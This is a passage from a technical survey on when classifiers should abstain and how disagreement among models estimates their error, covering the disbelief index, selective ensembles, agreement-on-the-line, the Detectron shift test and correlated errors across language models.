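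For a single cut-off, with 100 labels and $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is 168 percentage points. No two error rates can differ by more than 100 points, so LESS keeps every cut-off and withholds every prediction. The margin falls to 100 points at about 320 labels and to ten points at about 48,000.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, use a margin that narrows faster when the best rule makes few errors. If some cut-off fits 1,000 training patients perfectly, their margin is about 16 points, compared with 60 for LESS. They also prove that a refused share that falls quickly, an active learner that saves many labels, and a small disagreement coefficient occur together. With noisy labels, however, "quickly" means that their bound on the refused share falls towards the best rule's error rate,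 apart from logarithmic factors, and not to zero.

A classifier that matches the best rule on every case it answers can still be wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease despite very low measurements. The best cut-off and every cut-off close to it label these patients healthy, so the classifier does too. If the best cut-off is right about everyone else and the classifier withholds predictions for half of all patients, none of them from this group, its error rate on the remaining half is 20%, twice the best cut-off's error rate over all patients.

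### Testing the idea on small medical datasets

Wiener and El-Yaniv also turned LESS into a score that ranks inputs by how safe they are to answer. For a new input $x$, they fit the best classifier they can, then fit another that must give $x$ the opposite label. The score, which they call the disbelief index, is the increase in training error:

$$D(x) = \hat R(\tilde f_x) - \hat R(\hat f),$$

where $\hat f$ is the unrestricted classifier and $\tilde f_x$ the restricted one. A low score means that a classifier with the opposite answer fits the data almost as well, so $x$ is among the first inputs to refuse. Like the two tests for linear classifiers, this searches for a dissenting rule directly and doesn't depend on a sampler to find one.

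Finding the exact minimum number of errors is computationally hard when labels are noisy, so they approximated it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting a boundary between classes. They added $x$ to the data with the opposite label, gave it ten times the weight of all the other examples combined, and refitted. To reduce noise, they repeated this on 11 bootstrap samples and took the median score.

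The tests used six medical datasets, with 100 training patients each and 500 random splits. The baseline was the common practice of refusing the inputs closest to the classifier's boundary. With linear classifiers, the disbelief index had lower error on five datasets over a wide range in the share of inputs answered, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on the sixth, Hepatitis. With a more flexible boundary, the disbelief index did better on all six.

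On the Pima diabetes data, refusing by distance never brought the error below 8%, however many patients it refused, while refusing by the disbelief index steadily reduced the error to zero. On the Haberman data, about survival after breast-cancer surgery, the disbelief index reached error rates that refusing by distance could not match, whatever share of patients it answered. One likely reason is that a patient unlike anyone in the training data can still be far from the decision boundary, so refusing by distance treats this patient as an easy case. The disbelief index would be low for this patient, because changing the label of an isolated point adds little training error.

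These experiments support the ranking but not the guarantee, because with 100 examples LESS would have withheld its prediction for every patient if it had used the theoretical margin. Showing that a classifier has low error when it answers only a small share of cases also takes a large test set. If it answers for 15 test patients and gets all of them right, its true error rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

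### Abstaining when retrained models differ

With neural networks, the usual substitute for the version space is a set of networks trained on nearly the same data. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) addresses the problem that a network's prediction for one person may depend on the random seed, or on whether one other person was in the training set. A selective ensemble consists of several trained networks. It returns the majority label if the vote is lopsided enough to pass a statistical test, and abstains otherwise.

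A standard two-sided test at the 5% level requires a larger share of the votes in a smaller ensemble. Fifteen votes are enough with 20 networks, and nine are needed with ten, but five networks can't pass even if they all agree. The test concerns which label the training procedure would produce most often, which may not be the input's true label.

In the paper's experiments, single networks trained with different seeds, or with one training example left out, gave some test inputs conflicting labels. In each of ten runs comparing 24 selective ensembles, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels to any test input. The theoretical guarantee is looser. If $\alpha$ is the statistical test's error level and an ensemble abstains on at most a share $\beta$ of inputs, two ensembles differ with probability at most $2(\alpha + \beta)$, which is 30% when $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%.

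Consistency matters because a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on a random seed, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. If every network diagnoses a collapsed lung by relying on the chest drain used to treat it, they will all miss the same untreated patients, and retraining will reproduce the mistake. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer when labels are noisy. If every network correctly gives "positive" a probability of 60%, they all predict "positive" and are wrong 40% of the time. This may be why total uncertainty, which includes label noise, was a better guide to abstention than disagreement in Hofman and colleagues' tests.

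### Who is refused

The error rate among answered inputs can be low only because the classifier refuses many inputs, so it means little without the share answered. Even together, the two figures can miss large differences between groups. In the blood test with separate cut-offs for women and men, if 18 of 20 randomly chosen training patients are women, the disputed gap covers on average 10% of women and 50% of men. The classifier is never wrong when it answers, but it refuses men five times as often as women. If half of future patients are men, the overall figures are a 0% error rate and a 70% answered share, neither of which shows this difference.

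Labelling more men would fix this, and the refusals show where those labels are needed. Until then, how the men fare depends on what happens after a refusal. A prompt appointment with a good specialist might serve them better than the classifier, but a long wait could leave them worse off than an imperfect answer. Abstaining reduces total errors only if the person who takes over makes fewer mistakes on the refused cases than the classifier's best guess would. That guess is wrong on one in three of the disputed faces. A careful person who knew the true rule could probably do better, but someone with only the same ten images would not.

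## Estimating a classifier's error from disagreement, without labels

A classifier can abstain on individual inputs, but someone deciding whether to release it needs to know its error rate over all the inputs it will receive. Measuring that rate takes correct labels, which are scarce in a few-shot problem. Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and it is easy to run two classifiers on a thousand of them and count how often they disagree. If the classifiers' error rates could be estimated from that count, the estimate would not require labels.

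### What logic alone guarantees

Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 10%. They never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of inputs if they never make a mistake on the same input. In general, two classifiers with error rate $\varepsilon$ can disagree on a fraction of inputs between 0 and $2\varepsilon$.

Disagreement sets a lower limit on error. When two classifiers give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 10%. But no amount of agreement sets an upper limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proves a similar result for models that judge pairs of claims, where one claim in each pair is true and the other false. A model that accepts both contradicts itself, so it must have made a mistake, whichever claim is true. But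 if two models both accept only the false claim, their verdicts look the same as they would if that claim were true.

### Networks that disagree about as often as they err

In practice, disagreement often falls near the middle of the possible range. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as either one errs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same for networks trained on the same dataset with different random seeds, a method that requires no extra labels. In their tests of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. For example, networks trained from different starting weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on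 30.7% of the test images. Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks that differed in width or other training settings.

The estimate was less precise with 2,000 training images. The networks misclassified 50% to 60% of test images, and error ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times disagreement, so a disagreement rate of 50% could mean an error rate from 35% to 65%. Even this training set is much larger than a few-shot one, with 200 images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

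### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of the networks' votes. Take all the photographs that 80% of training runs would label "positive". Two independently trained networks give such a photograph different labels with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these photographs really are positive. A randomly chosen network mislabels 20% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones, so its expected error is also $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The same argument works for any share of votes $q$, since the expected disagreement and the expected error are both $2q(1-q)$. Every photograph belongs to one such group, so the two rates are equal over the whole set:

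$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(h, h')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{err}(h)\big],$$

where $h$ and $h'$ come from independent training runs and $\rho$ is their disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues call this the *generalization disagreement equality*, and they extend the proof to any number of classes.

When the votes are calibrated, the true label behaves like the vote of one more network. Freund and colleagues used much the same reasoning for their two-member committee, but they assumed a correct prior, a stronger condition. The equality between disagreement and error requires this behavior only on average within each group, not for each input. Nakkiran and Bansal had found many inputs on which networks disagree more often than they err and many on which the reverse holds, and the two kinds roughly cancelled out.

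The 32% is the error rate of a single network. A majority vote would label all the photographs in this group "positive" and mislabel only 20% of them, so pairwise disagreement overstates the error of a majority-vote ensemble. The estimate also depends on the networks being calibrated. If only 60% of the photographs were positive, the networks would still disagree on 32% of them, but each would mislabel 44%.

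### The equality in the face task

The face task satisfies the equality exactly if the sampler draws each of the three rules equally often and the eight combinations of attributes are equally common. Two independent draws give different rules with probability 2/3, and different rules disagree on 1/4 of faces. The expected disagreement is therefore 1/6, which is also the expected error rate of a single rule.

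But no single pair of rules gives this figure, because a pair disagrees on either a quarter of faces or none. One time in three, both draws produce the same rule, so the measured disagreement is zero even though that rule has a 2/3 chance of being wrong. One pair would therefore not be enough with ten ambiguous images. Jiang and colleagues found that one pair of networks was usually enough in their experiments, which they call surprising because their theory covers only the average over many training runs.

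More samples don't help if the sampler never produces one of the three rules. With only two rules, the expected disagreement falls to one-eighth while the expected error stays at one-sixth. A sampler that always finds the same rule, as MAML did, produces no disagreement.

When hypotheses are trained to differ, their disagreement can overestimate their error instead, because they aren't independent draws. In the example of cows and camels, one DivDis head classifies by the animal and the other by the background. They disagree on half of a balanced pool of photographs, but the first head is always right and the second is wrong half the time, so their average error is only a quarter.

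### Checking the condition takes the labels it was meant to save

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. The equality holds if the votes are calibrated on the new inputs, but checking this requires labels for those inputs, and anyone with those labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this point to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the critique, though they suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new inputs resemble the training data.

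Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added images with more disagreement. Calibration worsened as they added these images, even on CIFAR-10, so the error estimate is least justified when disagreement is high, which is when it matters most. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10.

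Disagreement could still be useful despite Kirsch and Gal's results. As they added more disputed images, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. They accept that this pattern is real but argue that the calibration measures don't explain it. The theoretical limit on the gap is also loose. For the networks trained from different starting weights on 10,000 images, the limit based on Jiang and colleagues' measure of calibration error was 9.8 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

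Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof, which shows that the equality doesn't depend on having several hypotheses. Any model that outputs probabilities implies its own error rate. If it gives a photograph an 80% chance of being positive and we pick a label at random with those odds, its probabilities imply that the label will be wrong 32% of the time. The disagreement rate is the same calculation with vote shares in place of probabilities. It reflects total uncertainty, including label noise, and not only doubt about which hypothesis is right. This suits an error estimate, which should count all errors whatever their cause. A single well-calibrated model, such as TabPFN on some small tables, could also provide this estimate without any sampling.

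### When the pictures change style

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality under distribution shift with PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They trained pairs of ImageNet-pretrained networks on one style and tested them on all four. The table gives some of the results.

| Trained on → tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs → photographs | 2% | 3% |
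| Cartoons → photographs | 14% | 13% |
| Cartoons → art | 26% | 25% |
| Art → sketches | 39% | 36% |
| Sketches → photographs | 52% | 29% |
| Photographs → cartoons | 67% | 21% |
| Photographs → sketches | 72% | 25% |

The equality held approximately for most pairs of styles, but it clearly failed for the last three in the table. Networks trained on photographs mislabeled most sketches, and they often agreed on the same wrong label. Their error rate on cartoons was more than twice that of networks trained on cartoons and tested on art, even though their disagreement rate was slightly lower. The logical lower limit still holds, but it isn't much help here, since 21% disagreement guarantees only that the average error is at least 10.5%.

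### Correcting the estimate with a line

Disagreement can understate error by a similar amount on old and new data, in which case comparing the two may cancel out the bias. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that makes this possible. For many kinds of shift, if we plot each network's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the original data, the points fall on a straight line. When they do, the agreement rates of pairs of networks fall on nearly the same line, and plotting agreement takes no labels. The method has four steps:

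1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the original setting.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the original data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
3. Fit a line to the agreement rates, after rescaling them with the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, $\Phi^{-1}$, which makes the points straighter.
4. Use the same line to convert each network's original accuracy into a predicted accuracy on the new data.

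If the fitted line has slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the prediction is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + b.$$

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network that is 95% accurate on the original test set should therefore be about 88.6% accurate on the new one. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

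A refined version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data, and needs at least three networks. The table gives its average error in percentage points. The last column is for average thresholded confidence (ATC), which calculates the share of new inputs on which a network's confidence exceeds a threshold learned from labelled data.

| New data | Agreement line | Raw agreement | ATC |
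|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set | 2.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| fMoW, satellite images | 1.3 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| RxRx1, cell images from other batches | 0.3 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from another hospital | 5.5 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam, other wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, and the predictions were much worse. Baek and colleagues point out that users can anticipate this failure without labels by checking whether the agreement rates form a line. However, the check relies on an observed regularity, and there is no proof that agreement and accuracy must always lose their linear patterns together. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers divided images by how blue they were because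 their theory predicted that this would separate agreement from accuracy.

Many few-shot classifiers consist of a pretrained network with a new final layer, and these may be too alike for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of varying them: starting the final layer from different random weights, shuffling the training data, and training on different subsets of it. Only different starting weights reliably produced the matching lines. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, predictions were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with different starting weights, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with different subsets. In the last two cases, the classifiers agreed almost as often on the corrupted images as on clean ones, so the line predicted too small a drop in accuracy. The paper also found the method unreliable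 for pretrained models used without further training.

A more basic problem is that the method starts from accuracy measured on the original data, which a few-shot learner has too few labels to estimate precisely. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from ten held-out labels has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and fitting the line more precisely can't remove that error.

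Broader tests are also less encouraging than the first results. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting performance without new labels, including the agreement line, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most often, but generally failed on natural shifts such as a change of camera or background. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes much of this unreliability to relying only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased when the data changes. It proposes adding evidence from a separate foundation model. This should help if the second model makes different mistakes.

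### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

A less ambitious use of disagreement is to detect that the inputs have changed in a way that could make a classifier unreliable, without estimating its error rate. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a test for this called the Detectron. Like Wiener and El-Yaniv's disbelief index, it trains classifiers to dissent instead of waiting for a sampler to produce one that does. It works as follows:

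1. Take a small set of unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
2. Train a second classifier to label the original training data correctly while contradicting the first classifier on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Remove the inputs on which it succeeds and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total. Record the share of new inputs that at least one of them contradicted.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with fresh inputs from the original setting, to find how much disagreement is normal.
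5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new inputs is higher than in 95% of those repetitions.

The training data has to take priority, or the new classifiers could contradict the original one on every new input. With ten new inputs, the Detectron gives each a weight of 1/11, so contradicting all ten counts for less than labelling one more training example correctly.

The table shows how often each method detected a real shift. Each method would also raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

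| Data | New inputs | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% |

(The entropy version compares the predictive entropy of the classifiers on old and new inputs.)

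On Camelyon17, the Detectron nearly always detected the change from ten unlabelled tissue images, while disagreement within an ordinary ensemble rarely revealed it even with 50. The ensemble's predictive entropy detected the change 82% of the time with 50 images, but only 14% with ten. The ensemble's networks presumably agreed on many labels that the training data did not determine, whereas the Detectron deliberately searched for, and found, classifiers that fitted the data about as well but gave different labels.

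The test can work with few new inputs, but it needs plenty of data from the original setting. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it may miss harmful shifts when the training data leaves the classifier underspecified, as is normal in few-shot problems. With ten labelled photographs and 512 features, for example, a linear classifier could contradict another on 50 new photographs from any setting, so comparing disagreement on old and new inputs would not help detect a shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives bounds for a related approach. The number of unlabelled inputs they require grows with the complexity of the set of classifiers that rarely disagree with the deployed one on original data.

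An alarm shows that the training data supports other answers on the new inputs, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is wrong about them. The test also assumes that the correct rule has stayed the same. If doctors change the definition of a disease but the patients stay the same, no comparison of unlabelled inputs can detect the change.

### What 30 random labels would show

Labelling a small test set avoids most of these assumptions. If a classifier has error rate $e$, it labels 30 randomly chosen inputs correctly with probability $(1-e)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when

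$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 9.5\%.$$

If someone labels 30 random inputs and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the classifier's error rate is below about 9.5%. One error raises this limit to 15%, and three errors raise it to 24%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses the zero-error formula to conclude that a language model that fails a question 256 times in a row has less than a 1.2% chance of answering it correctly on any one attempt.

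These limits are wide, but they hold for any classifier, calibrated or not, as long as the labels are correct and the inputs are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on. They would also have revealed the worst failures on PACS with very few labels. The networks trained on photographs were wrong about 72% of sketches, so the chance that such a network would label five random sketches all correctly is about 0.2%.

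Thirty labels is still three times as many as the face task supplies for training. In that task, they would help choose a classifier as well as test it, since a wrong rule has only a 0.02% chance of fitting 30 random faces. But using the same labels for both makes the result look too good. If 20 classifiers each have a 20% error rate and make their mistakes independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them labels ten random inputs perfectly. To allow for choosing among 20 classifiers, the upper limit on the error rate after 30 correct answers has to rise from 9.5% to about 18%.

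### Why the labels an active learner requested don't count

Labels collected through active learning make a poor test set because they aren't a random sample. In the face task, an active learner requests labels only for the three combinations with exactly two of the attributes. A classifier that follows one of the two wrong rules mislabels two of these combinations, so its error rate on such faces is 67%, compared with 25% on all faces. A rule that selects typical examples, as TypiClust does, would probably make the error rate look too low. In either case, a classifier that has already trained on the labels will usually fit them, so its score on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs.

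A learner can correct the first of these problems by choosing inputs at random with known probabilities and weighting each label by one over its input's probability of selection, as Beygelzimer and colleagues do. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 40 of 100 disputed inputs and 18 of 900 undisputed ones, so its true error rate is 5.8%. The learner requests a label for each disputed input with probability 1/2 and for each undisputed input with probability 1/30, which gives about 80 labels.

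| | Expected labels | Expected errors found | Weight of each | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed inputs | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Other inputs | 30 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20.6 | | 58 |

Without weights, the estimated error rate would be about 26%. With weights, it averages 58 in 1,000, or 5.8%, but any single estimate can be far off. There is a 54% chance that the learner finds none of the 18 errors on undisputed inputs, and the estimate will then be around 4%. Each of those errors it does find adds three percentage points.

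Weights can't help if the learner always picks the input with the highest disagreement score, as most of the rules in the experiments do, because inputs on which the hypotheses agree then have no chance of being labelled. Multiplying the 67% error rate on disputed faces by their share of all faces, three-eighths, gives the correct overall error rate of 25%, but only because the classifier makes no mistakes where the three rules agree. If the true rule were about earrings, the calculation would miss every error on faces where the rules agree. A few labels for randomly chosen faces could reveal such errors, provided the learner doesn't train on them.

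## When all the hypotheses make the same mistake

Disagreement among hypotheses can reveal only the errors they don't share. Suppose the true rule in the face task is "wears earrings", and half of all new faces wear them, whatever their other attributes. The three pair rules still agree on five-eighths of faces, but half of those unanimous labels are wrong.

*False agreement* occurs when two or more hypotheses give an input the same wrong label. In this example, it happens on 31% of all faces.

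### How often two classifiers share an error

With only two classes, two classifiers that are both wrong about an input must have given it the same label. The false-agreement rate is then the chance that both err. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, it equals

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the rate for independent errors. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the errors coincide than they would by chance. A correlation of 0 means one classifier's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means both fail on exactly the same inputs. The table applies the formula to two classifiers that each have an error rate of 10%.

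| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | One's errors that the other exposes | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 67% | 3.9% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 58% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

(With more than two classes, the formula gives the chance that both are wrong, which is an upper limit on false agreement because they may choose different wrong labels.)

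You can't estimate the correlation between errors from unlabelled predictions alone. A disagreement rate of 11.5% fits the third row, but it also fits two classifiers that each have a 6.1% error rate and make errors independently. Their false-agreement rate would be 0.4%, about a tenth of the third row's rate.

Adding hypotheses helps only with errors they don't share. Suppose 3% of inputs mislead every hypothesis, and each hypothesis also errs independently on 7.2% of the rest, for a total error rate of 10%. Two hypotheses are both wrong on 3.5% of inputs. Five are all wrong on 3.0%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 3%. A unanimous vote can also become less reliable as hypotheses are added. The share of unanimous labels that are wrong rises from 4.0% with two hypotheses to 6.1% with ten, because independent errors prevent many correct unanimous votes, while the shared mistakes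 remain unanimous.

### Where shared errors come from

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often several hypotheses trained on one dataset all misclassify the same input in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Some errors depend on the learner's random seed, so retraining with a new seed may correct them. Others come from the sample itself, so most seeds repeat them. In their example, a small group of qualified applicants is missing from the training data. The data then gives no reason to treat them differently from unqualified applicants, so every model may reject them.

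If such a group makes up 10% of the population, ten random examples will miss it 35% of the time. It takes 44 examples to bring that chance below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid needing more data in the worst case. Giving each hypothesis a different half of the ten examples doesn't help if the group is missing from all ten. If one half includes one member of the group, though, the two hypotheses may disagree about the group and so draw attention to it. But splitting the examples leaves each hypothesis with only five to learn from.

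Wrong labels have a similar effect, because every hypothesis that fits them learns the same mistake.

Classifiers can make the same mistake because they share pretrained features. If a fixed pretrained network gives two photographs the same features, every final layer fitted to it gives them the same label. When their true labels differ, every classifier is wrong about one of the two. For example, if the features don't encode earrings, classifiers trained on them would all fail to learn a rule about earrings.

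Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network lets the hypotheses differ more, but perhaps not much more. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from the same network tend to settle in the same region of weight space, which limits their diversity. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that models disagree less the longer they are trained as a single model before being split. Adapting one pretrained network to ten photographs is an extreme case, because nearly all the training is shared.

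A new seed changes a network's starting weights but not its tendency to learn the easiest feature. This is probably why an ordinary ensemble on Waterbirds contained no good hypothesis.

The hypothesis class may not contain the right rule. For example, if a disease occurs at both high and very low blood measurements, no single cut-off is right for everyone. More labels make the plausible cut-offs agree, but every cut-off still misdiagnoses the patients with very low measurements. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of error invisible because comparing the available models can't reveal it.

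A hypothesis class without the right rule violates the first premise of the argument for trusting a unanimous label, and wrong training labels violate the second. The other sources of shared mistakes usually mean that the learner never considered the right rule.

### Ensembles whose members grow alike

Hypotheses can also stop disagreeing for reasons that have little to do with how much they have learned from the data. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this *epistemic uncertainty collapse*. The simplest case is a committee in which each member averages the predictions of several networks. If single networks' predictions for an input have variance $v$, averages over $M$ independently trained networks have variance $v/M$. Averaging over 64 networks therefore reduces the variance to $v/64$, although the data is the same.

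Kirsch trained ten groups of networks on four noisy points from a sine curve and compared the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from one network to 64, the disagreement between groups shrank, even far from the four points.

He suggests that a wide network may internally average over many smaller predictors, which would make ensembles of wide networks behave like these groups. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but were about as accurate. He then extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. These results fit his explanation, but he acknowledges that they don't prove it.

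*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a related result for a simplified network that predicts numbers and trains only its last layer. The result assumes that the network has more features than training examples, as a few-shot learner usually does. Averaging infinitely many such networks gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance among the members measures how far a finite network's prediction is expected to lie from the infinite one's. It therefore reflects the effect of using a larger network, which generally differs from the effect of adding data.

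Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, report the most worrying result for small datasets. They trained ensembles of ten image networks on different numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs and measured disagreement by mutual information. With 1,000 photographs or more, disagreement fell as data increased, as theory predicts. Below 1,000, networks with less data disagreed less. Disagreement also became about the same for correct and wrong predictions, so it no longer helped to tell them apart.

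The networks' votes may still have differed in those tests. Mutual information is low when every network spreads its probability across many classes, even if their top choices differ. Jiang and colleagues compared votes, and with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images they found disagreement about as large as the error. Fellaji and Pennerath also found no such reversal on handwritten digits. Anyone using mutual information in a few-shot learner should still check whether it separates right from wrong predictions on their task.

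Networks can also keep agreeing when a shift in the data increases their errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in ensembles of graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected data. The members were trained independently and had different weights, but they computed nearly the same function.

Disagreement within an ensemble can decrease yet reveal a larger share of what the ensemble doesn't know. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided language models' avoidable prediction loss into a part that an ensemble removes by averaging, which reflects disagreement, and a part that remains. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the first part by 31% and the second by 42%, so disagreement accounts for a larger share of the larger models' avoidable loss.

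### Fifteen language models and the claims they both accept

The most detailed measurements of false agreement come from language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The datasets included simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about film reviews. For each pair of models, the researchers measured the share of false claims that both accepted.

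Each verdict was obtained in two ways. The first was the probability that the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second came from a *probe*, a small classifier fitted to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. Only the probes were trained on labelled claims.

When models gave text answers at the ordinary threshold, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. Much of this came from a bias towards "Yes", so the researchers adjusted each model's threshold until its text answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table compares text answers with probes after that adjustment.

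| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes making fewer mistakes. The mistakes they did make were at least as correlated as those in the text answers. A second type of probe gave a similar result, with false agreement falling from 14.5% to 8.8%.

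Choosing models from different families made the probes' errors less correlated but did little to reduce false agreement. With the first type of probe, the average correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

If two classifiers each have a 10% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement, where both give the same wrong answer, from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the less correlated partner has a 15% error rate, false agreement goes back up to 4.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found rates from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models and datasets, so knowing which families two models belong to is a poor substitute for measuring how often they make the same mistake.

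### Shared contradictions as a lower bound

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

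Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. From those six contradictions, we can infer that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, but the real rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the shared error doesn't produce a shared contradiction. The researchers prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't guarantee a higher lower bound.

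How much false agreement the method catches depends on how the models make their mistakes. After the correction for the "Yes" bias, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. This training makes contradictions rarer, so the lower bound can fall close to zero even when many shared errors remain.

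A similar check works for image classifiers. A tissue photograph and its mirror image should have the same diagnosis, so if two classifiers both call the original "tumour" and the mirror image "no tumour", they are both wrong about one of the images. The check would miss the error if both classifiers consistently mistook a staining pattern for a tumour, because they would give the same diagnosis for both images.

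### Wrong answers that many models give

When there are more than two possible answers, models can be wrong in different ways, so another measure of shared error is how often they choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
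|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models were more likely to agree on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were more likely to be shared, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for this comparison, because some wrong options are tempting and some answer keys are wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimate the expected agreement from the wrong answers that other models give to the same question. This baseline suits a comparison between pairs of models, but for someone who relies on the answer, the danger is a tempting option that misleads every model.

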